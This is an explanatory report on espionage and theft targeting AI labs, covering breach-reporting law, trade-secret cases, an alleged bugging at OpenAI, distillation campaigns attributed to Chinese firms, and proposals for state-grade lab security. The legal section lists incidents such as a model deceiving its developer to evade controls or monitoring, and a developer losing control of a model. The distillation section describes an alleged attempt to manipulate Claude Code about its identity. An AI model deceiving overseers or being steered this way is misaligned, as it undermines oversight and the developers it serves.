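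A later incident fits the dates best, though the evidence for it is one man's recollection and an inference about his shares. If that incident happened, it, not the forum breach, prompted the best-known internal warning about espionage at an AI lab, and outsiders can't assess it at all.

### The warning and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner said that within days of sending the memo to board members, he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy about it. The board had apparently pressed them on security. He received a formal warning from human resources and said someone there told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

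*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. He said he had shared it with three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He considered the line harmless because OpenAI had already announced a four-year planning horizon for the superalignment team. Morris, citing the news site The Information, reports instead that the company accused him of leaking to journalists.

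By his account, OpenAI also complained that he had not been forthcoming during its investigation, and that he had told outside researchers he thought AGI would become a government project. He said the company told him this was "a firing and not a warning" because it had already warned him over the memo. He did not say that the memo was the only reason, so his claim is narrower than the headline of Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* suggests. He also conceded that he had not always been diplomatic about security.

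OpenAI didn't respond to Transformer's request for comment that June. In July, Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation". His account and the company's may conflict less than they seem to. A company could fire someone for a leak, decide against leniency because of an earlier warning over a memo, and still deny that the memo led to the dismissal.

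In *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the story looked like retaliation against a whistleblower if it was true and complete, but cautioned that it was only one side. Aschenbrenner said he turned down equity worth nearly $1 million because he would have had to sign an agreement to get it, and refusing left him able to tell his story. But he also had a reason to seek attention, since he launched an AGI-focused investment fund at about the same time, as Goldman describes.

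### Did OpenAI have to report the breach in 2023?

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

On the known facts, OpenAI's silence also looks lawful under more general laws. State breach-notification laws protect people whose personal data has been taken, and published accounts don't suggest that this hacker took any. The federal rule requiring companies to disclose serious cyberattacks to investors took effect only in December 2023, and it covers companies with publicly traded securities, which OpenAI did not have. Trade-secret law punishes the thief but doesn't require the victim to tell anyone. A contract with a partner could still have required notice.

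### Would a lab have to report a similar breach today?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of incident:

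- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

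The forum breach matches none of them. No one has said that the hacker reached model weights, and nobody was hurt. The clause on catastrophic risk covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law counts intangible property, so stolen secrets could in principle reach that figure. But a frontier model must have caused the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. The clause therefore doesn't cover a person breaking into a forum.

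Even if a foreign intelligence service copied all the weights of a lab's best model, SB 53 would not require the lab to report the theft until someone died or was injured as a result. By then, the lab might have no way to connect the harm to its stolen model.

New York's RAISE Act, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its definition of a critical safety incident, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is almost word for word California's, so the shorter deadline applies to the same narrow set of events.

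New York had considered going further. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes a memo from the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, that included "disclose major security incidents" among four things labs needed to do. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 counted theft of weights, or unauthorized access to them, as an incident without requiring an injury. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the incident only had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That version also covered critical failures of a lab's technical or administrative controls. A forum breach might have counted as such a failure, but it would have been difficult to show that stolen discussions made critical harm more likely.

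| Would the lab have to report it? | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker reads secret methods on a staff forum | No | Probably not | No |
| A hacker copies model weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, with evidence of increased risk of critical harm | No |
| A hacker copies model weights, and someone is injured as a result | Yes | Probably | Yes |

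Both laws also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Neither law requires them to describe how they protect algorithmic secrets. A company that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York, so companies have a reason to leave optional promises out of it.

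Even when a lab has to report an incident, the public may not learn which lab filed the report. California and New York exempt these reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively.

### What the California law would change for an employee

An employee who wrote a memo like Aschenbrenner's today might have more protection. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* reproduces a June 2024 open letter in which thirteen current and former staff of AI labs complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly addresses this by forbidding a developer to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a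 catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority over them.

A member of the superalignment team might have counted as such an employee, and a board member as such a recipient. The memo's content would have been less likely to qualify, because its author would have needed reasonable cause to believe that poor security created a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That would have been hard to argue about the models of 2023, though it is easier to argue now.

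If the memo qualified, an employee would first have to show that it was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A remark like the one Aschenbrenner attributes to OpenAI, about why he was fired rather than warned, would be important evidence in such a case.

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for these concerns and to share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter, so an employee could reach the board without signing the memo. Bores's original list for New York included not firing employees who flag risks, but the final RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

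## What other thefts and attempted thefts of AI technology have been reported?

Ding copied documents that Google let him open, and the 2023 hacker got into OpenAI's staff forum. Other people have reportedly stolen or tried to steal AI companies' technology by emailing malware to employees, taking files to a competitor, applying for jobs under false names and hiding a recorder in a meeting room. The largest campaigns rely on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

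### Phishing emails to OpenAI staff

In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group known as SweetSpecter had tried to infect its employees' computers with malware earlier that year. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reports that the group posed as a ChatGPT user seeking customer support and emailed attachments that could take screenshots and send data back to the attackers. OpenAI said its security controls blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes.

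The security firm Proofpoint had described what was almost certainly the same campaign in May 2024, under nearly the same name. It found fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization. Proofpoint's report makes the attempt fairly well supported. The evidence that the Chinese government was involved is weaker, because "China-based" describes only where the attackers seem to work. China's government has repeatedly denied that organizations in the country carry out cyberattacks.

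### Engineers who move to a rival

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone to court twice over secrets that it says left with its engineers. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who had planned to join OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI induced the theft, or that the employees used anything stolen in their new jobs (Claims Journal, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, 2026).

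xAI tried again with a complaint about Li, and Lin dismissed that too on 15 June. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential about xAI's chatbot, Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she held, in a ruling that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarizes. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so xAI can appeal but can't file the claim again.

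In both rulings, Lin considered only whether the allegations, if true, would make OpenAI liable, not whether anyone took xAI's files. The claim against Li is part of the separate suit.

Even with good evidence of copying, xAI would have had trouble proving that the copied material was used. The law firm Beck Reed Riden asks in its blog post *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* how anyone could prove that a particular stolen file or method had shaped anything inside a frontier model. A US lab that suspected a Chinese competitor would face the same problem, and a US court would have little power to make that competitor hand over its records.

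No foreign state appears in either xAI suit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes a criminal case in which prosecutors accuse three engineers of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies and of moving confidential data to places including Iran. Prosecutors charged them with conspiracy, theft and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage. The secrets reportedly concern processor security and cryptography, so the case is only loosely related to AI.

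### Applicants with false identities

Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it warned investors in a securities filing that it had been and would continue to be "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

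Anthropic's statement is good evidence that people applied under false names. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic was describing something that had already happened, and a company can be liable for false statements to investors. The statement is poor evidence of espionage, though, because it includes no number or country, and some impostors only want a salary. North Korea has placed many remote workers in US companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the state.

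### The listening device at OpenAI

On about 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The recorder's contents were encrypted. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) is the original official account. According to the complaint it summarizes, people often used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments.

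Prosecutors say security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to enter it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), they also say he went into the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, ID and a second, similar recorder. He had allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars, and a chatbot to ask about building a recording device.

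Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications. He is not charged with theft or espionage, and the offence does not have to involve a trade secret or a foreign government.

In a court filing of 25 November, prosecutors added that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, many of which may contain trade secrets. They said Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some, sorted by date and content. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), the filing also covers WhatsApp messages between Alfozan, representatives of a Saudi ministry and a member of the Saudi royal family. In May 2026 the royal allegedly told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and he replied "100". Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan's wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia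 in October on tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail on 19 October as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that on 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government.

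Alfozan's lawyer argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that it was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors were due to ask a judge on 3 December to return Alfozan to custody.

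If prosecutors ever charge Alfozan with espionage, they will have a different problem from the one they had with Ding, whose contacts with Chinese state bodies came months after the copying. Alfozan's alleged messages with the Saudi royal came about four months before the latest recordings, but prosecutors have not publicly shown that he sent anyone a recording or made one because a Saudi official asked him to. He could have talked to officials about a job at home and recorded his bosses for unrelated reasons.

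### Palantir and Nvidia

The Financial Times discussed the bug in a 24 November 2026 article about espionage against technology companies. Constantin's account of the article mentions two other incidents, but neither is a reported theft of AI technology.

In one case, prosecutors charged a Russian with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US military. The charge doesn't establish that the motive was to recruit or threaten the employees, as a foreign intelligence service might.

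The other concerns Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, Huang resigned in November after reports about personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, and returned less than two weeks later. The board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset.

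### How distillation works

Developers invented distillation to make their own models cheaper to run. They train a large "teacher" model, then train a smaller "student" to imitate it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A developer who owns the teacher can train the student to match all of those probabilities, which contain far more information than the one token the teacher picks.

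An outsider usually sees only the teacher model's finished text, which is less informative but still useful. The outsider sends the teacher many prompts and records the answers. Training then adjusts the student model's weights to make each token of the recorded answers more probable given the prompt. This is supervised fine-tuning, the method developers use to teach a model from examples written by people, except that a competitor's model wrote the examples.

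The most valuable answers show the teacher's reasoning. A student learns little about how to solve hard mathematics problems from final answers alone, but it can imitate every step of a worked solution. The industry calls this reasoning the "chain of thought", and several labs hide or summarize it partly to make distillation harder. A distiller can also ask the teacher which of two answers is better and reward the student for producing the preferred kind.

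The copier doesn't get the teacher model's weights or its developer's methods, so it needs a reasonably capable model to start with and the chips to train it. The student model tends to become good at the tasks the prompts covered but may fall well short of the teacher on other tasks.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies allege that the companies extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier.

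| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve coding, customer-service dialogue and image creation |
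| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve the reasoning and coding of M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding and agentic functions of Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Took billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data, and also used Claude Opus |

US labs restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly spread their requests over several routes. Some requests went directly to the labs' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send questions to a model. Others went through cloud providers, or through aggregators that offer many models and remove information about the user. The agencies also describe a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", that bypass geographic restrictions and make requests hard to trace. To save money, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them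 among teams of developers.

When a lab blocked one route, software switched to another. The distillers also checked the quality of the answers in case a lab was deliberately feeding them bad ones. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

### How strong is the evidence for distillation?

The agencies write that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The quantities they give support this for the later stages of training, but not for the initial stage. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and a billion tokens is less than a hundredth of one per cent of that. The later stages, which teach a model to reason and follow instructions, need far less data. DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 includes fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, so even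 one or two million good exchanges would exceed that. Distillation could therefore account for much of how a Chinese model behaves without replacing the expensive initial training.

Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have combined several campaigns, but then their dates are wrong. For Moonshot, they list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and use.

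The agencies have stronger grounds for calling DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading. The figure is the estimated rental price of the chips for V3's official training. DeepSeek was fairly open about this, though, and stated in its technical report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

The labs had published more precise figures in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which has had the most publicity and comes first in the advisory, therefore accounted for less than one per cent of the exchanges. Google reported the same month that one campaign had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's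 reasoning.

Anthropic and Google can see their own logs, so they are well placed to know that somebody was collecting answers in bulk. Outsiders can't check how the labs worked out who was behind the accounts. The labs also compete with the companies they accuse and would gain if the US government restricted those companies. The agencies' agreement makes the accusations more credible, especially if the agencies used their own intelligence, but some of their evidence probably came from the labs.

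Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China's government has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. The threat doesn't address whether the distillation took place. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI models.

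### What "likely with Chinese government awareness" means

The agencies say that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In US intelligence reports, "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Saying that the government was aware of the activity is also a much weaker claim than saying that it directed or sponsored it. Several of the companies are among China's best-known AI developers, so it would be surprising if no official knew how they obtained their training data.

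Official awareness would not be enough to prove economic espionage either, because an official in Beijing could know about a campaign that a company ran purely for profit. As in Ding's case, prosecutors would need evidence of what the company's own people had in mind when they collected the answers.

### Is distillation theft?

In *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, Townsend (2026) puts the word "attack" in quotation marks when describing distillation. This caution is reasonable because the legal position is much less clear than for a stolen file. The agencies describe distillation as a "legitimate and useful technique", and in their summary they accuse the companies of breaching terms of use, which is normally a matter of contract.

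Trade-secret law is hard to apply here because a lab willingly shows its model's answers to customers. The lab could argue that each customer sees only a tiny part of what the model can do, and that the whole remains secret. That argument has some precedent in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), where a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

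The lab would also have to show that the copier used "improper means". Under the civil trade-secret statute, misrepresentation is improper, but reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, is not. A company that openly bought access and studied the answers would have a decent defence, and a better one than a company that used thousands of fake accounts. The transfer stations and false identities may matter more in court than the distillation itself.

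Copyright offers the labs little help, because US law protects only works with a human author. Most labs' terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to build competing models, so a lab could sue for breach of contract. But it would have to identify the company behind a chain of proxies and then enforce a US judgment in China.

### Why guarded buildings don't stop it

Locked rooms, vetted staff and limits on outgoing traffic protect what a lab wants to keep inside, but distillation means training another model on the answers that the lab sells. The copier gets these answers through the same connection as any other customer, and doesn't need a spy or a password to the lab's internal network. Someone could copy some of a model's abilities this way even if the lab could protect its weights against the best intelligence services in the world.

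Labs have to distinguish distillers from ordinary customers who use their models heavily. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and individual subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a large business. They also want labs, cloud providers and aggregators to compare records, because a campaign spread over many services may look harmless to each one. They suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful, but a lab that suspected the wrong account would be giving a paying customer worse answers without telling them.

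Martindale notes that direct distillation campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but buying conversations from third parties is harder to prevent. The seller may be a genuine customer who uses the model normally and sells the transcripts afterwards. A lab can fully prevent distillation only by withholding the model from customers, which would leave it with no income from selling access.

### The cases compared

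| Case | Who alleges it | What the accused took or sought | Is a foreign state shown? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | OpenAI; Proofpoint described a matching campaign | Data from employees' computers; the attempt failed | No; suspected China-based group | Good for the attempt, weak for a state role |
| xAI v. Li | xAI | Confidential information about Grok | No | Untested in the rulings on OpenAI |
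| xAI v. OpenAI | xAI | Source code and other secrets | No | Weak; the judge dismissed the case twice |
| Three Silicon Valley engineers | US prosecutors | Trade secrets from Google and others, probably not about AI | No; some data allegedly went to Iran | An indictment |
| False job applicants | Anthropic | Jobs at the company; motives unknown | No | Good that it happened, weak on espionage |
| Listening device at OpenAI, 2026 | US prosecutors | Recordings of confidential meetings | Alleged contacts with Saudi officials, but no proof that they received anything | Detailed allegations on the recording, weak on espionage |
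| Stalking of Palantir staff | US prosecutors | No reported theft | No; the accused is Russian | A criminal charge |
| Nvidia's chief executive | Press reports | No reported theft | Suspected Chinese ties, which Huang disputes | Weak as evidence of espionage |
| Distillation by six Chinese companies | NSA, CISA and FBI; US labs | Models' answers, in the millions | "Likely" awareness; no direction alleged | Good that large-scale copying occurred, mixed on the details |

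## Who used these cases to call for state-grade security, and what did they ask for?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the fullest argument for giving AI labs state-grade security, meaning protection that could withstand the best foreign intelligence services. He published it on 4 June 2024, three months after Ding's first indictment and a month before the public learned of the OpenAI breach. After a jury convicted Ding in January 2026, officials, think tanks and congressional witnesses also cited his case, but generally asked for much less.

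### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* starts from a prediction that a lab might build AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards, and that a lead of even months could decide a military contest. If so, a lab's secrets deserve the same protection as the blueprints for a stealth bomber or a nuclear submarine. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the assumptions behind this timetable needed more scrutiny. A slower timetable would make the rest of the argument less urgent, though not necessarily wrong.

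Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much. But he argued that once a model could do AI research by itself, a rival that stole its weights could immediately automate its own research. Data centres that can resist attacks by a state take years to design, so he wanted the work to begin long before the weights were worth stealing.

He considered algorithmic secrets the more urgent problem because he thought the labs were already inventing the methods AGI would depend on. He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he thought US chip export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He said thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although only dozens at each lab needed the details of any one breakthrough.

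He predicted that within 12 to 24 months the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China, and that the damage would be irreversible. That period ended in June 2026. None of the known cases shows such a leak, but a successful theft might never become public, so it is hard to say whether he was wrong.

Aschenbrenner thought the labs could do much more by themselves to protect their secrets, and pointed to trading firms that keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give one away in an hour's conversation. But he didn't believe that any company could withstand an all-out Chinese effort. He argued that only the government can vet staff intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking and draw on what the NSA knows about state hackers. He also relied on one unnamed security expert, who estimated that China would probably still get the weights if it made them its top priority,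 and that only something like a government project could cut the chance to below ten per cent.

He wanted data centres, including those that only run finished models, cut off from outside networks and guarded like secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, hold security clearances, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. The NSA or a similar body would regularly test security by trying to break in.

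Aschenbrenner's answer to the objection that all this would slow the labs down was that they faced a tragedy of the commons. A lab that accepted a 10 per cent slowdown alone would fall behind its American competitors, so no lab wants to go first. But if they all accepted it, the country would keep a lead it would otherwise lose to thieves. This also strengthens the case for government involvement, because a law can bind every lab at once.

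### What he took from the Ding case

Aschenbrenner gives the Ding case one sentence and a footnote. In the main text, he cites it as an example of China's "widespread industrial espionage" and calls it "probably just the tip of the iceberg". When he wrote this, prosecutors had charged Ding only with trade-secret theft, a charge that does not allege a foreign government's involvement. The charges also concerned chips and data-centre software, neither of which was among the two things Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect.

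The footnote makes a different and better-supported point. Aschenbrenner wrote that Google probably had the best security of any AI lab, yet Ding got files past it with a simple trick using Apple Notes. Google caught him only "because he did a bunch of other stupid things", such as openly starting a company in China. This point doesn't depend on whom Ding meant to help, so the later acquittal doesn't affect it.

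### From locked labs to "The Project"

A later chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the US government will be running an AGI effort by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thinks it should, partly because he doesn't want a chief executive to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal and doubts that competing companies would slow down for safety. But he writes that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project".

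He thought the project could stop short of literal nationalization and expected it to look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It might be a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Private companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

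Aschenbrenner described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", meaning he was predicting the project, not recommending it. That is hard to accept, because he also called it the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his account as "national securitisation" and argues that this framing makes the dangerous world it depicts more likely.

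He also expected espionage to help bring about the project. He wrote that once Chinese infiltration of the labs became clear, every member of Congress and national security official would have a strong opinion about it. On this view, public descriptions of a spy case can have political effects even if they are wrong.

### How descriptions of Ding's crime grew stronger

When officials announced the charges against Ding in March 2024, they warned about national security but alleged ordinary trade-secret theft. After the verdict in January 2026, FBI counterintelligence official Roman Rozhavsky went further, saying in the Justice Department's release that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The jury had not decided that, since a thief can intend to benefit a government without its knowledge. John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, was more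 careful, saying Ding had pursued "PRC government-aligned ventures", referring to the People's Republic of China.

On 2 February the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank focused on national security, published Jack Burnham's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). The article also made the stronger claim that Ding stole on behalf of the Chinese government, and said he had "worked with Chinese talent acquisition programs". The evidence prosecutors described was an application to one such programme.

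On 16 April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, another think tank, told the House select committee on China that Ding's thefts were "sparked by an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers". *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites the Justice Department's release for this claim, but the release mentions no intelligence officers. The approach Ding received was a job offer from a start-up, which came soon after he began copying. Judge Chhabria later saw no sign of government ties among Ding's colleagues in China.

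Mahmood also told the committee that a Chinese group called "Diplomatic Specter" had been sending deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff. He evidently meant SweetSpecter and its failed 2024 phishing campaign.

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to help companies resist economic espionage, presented Ding's case as one of four typical ones in his 22 April *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026). The others were thefts from a wind-turbine company, the telecoms company Nortel and Apple's self-driving car programme. Lyons didn't claim that Beijing had directed Ding. He was struck that Ding had openly used Google's designs to attract investors: "The theft was a credential." If Chinese investors reward stolen technology, people will steal it without being ordered to.

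The acquittal weakens this reading less than it weakens Mahmood's. But Lyons also told senators that the technology was "gone" and that cheap, state-subsidized Chinese products based on it would appear within several years. Chhabria later found that Ding had never built a product with the documents, although that doesn't rule out someone else having a copy. Fox News' report on the hearing, *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'*, opened with the claim that Ding "went on to use the technology to build a company". This overstated what Ding had done, which was to found a company and pitch it on Google's technology.

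The OpenAI forum breach is largely missing from these arguments. Aschenbrenner wrote before the breach became public, and neither Mahmood nor Lyons mentioned it in their written testimony.

### More prosecutions

Burnham's response to Ding's conviction was the mildest. He called for more prosecutions like it, more money and staff for the agency that enforces export controls, and closer scrutiny of Chinese access to federally funded research. None of these measures would change how a lab protects itself. Burnham noted that prosecutions for Chinese economic espionage often fail because it is difficult to prove that the defendant meant to benefit Beijing, and suggested that the Ding case might be a turning point. The espionage convictions failed in August over that same question of intent.

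David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, also asked for more prosecutions when the same House committee met on 25 June. The transcript, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), shows that nobody named Ding, who had been convicted five months earlier. The chairman, John Moolenaar, raised the AI example when he asked about that week's news that Alibaba had distilled Anthropic's models. Shedd called it part of China's "great heist". He wanted the White House and the Justice Department to give prosecutors incentives to pursue such cases, and a way to finish them after witnesses had fled to China.

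Lyons drew the opposite conclusion from Ding's conviction. He said the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, compared with thousands of incidents, and that punishing individuals doesn't affect the companies and investors behind them. "You cannot deter what a system incentivizes," he wrote. He proposed ten changes, several of which would apply to people who never steal anything themselves.

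The most far-reaching proposal would let the government designate foreign talent programmes, investors and other bodies as economic espionage organizations, much as it designates terrorist groups. Knowingly taking money from one would then be a crime, even if prosecutors couldn't prove the theft of any particular secret. This probably wouldn't have applied to Ding, because public accounts of his case don't say that the Shanghai talent plan ever paid him.

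Lyons also proposed extending criminal liability to companies that knowingly benefit from stolen secrets, and giving companies that report state-sponsored theft a share of the fines. He argued that a company that reports theft currently bears the cost of a long investigation, risks retaliation in China and gets nothing in return.

### Help that labs could refuse

Other proposals would have the government offer labs optional help in defending themselves. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made the clearest case for this on 7 May 2025, at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI trade secrets. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), she wanted to expand small voluntary programmes in which intelligence agencies warn labs about threats and officials help labs test new models. Asked whether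 this cooperation should be compulsory, she said, "No, most likely not."

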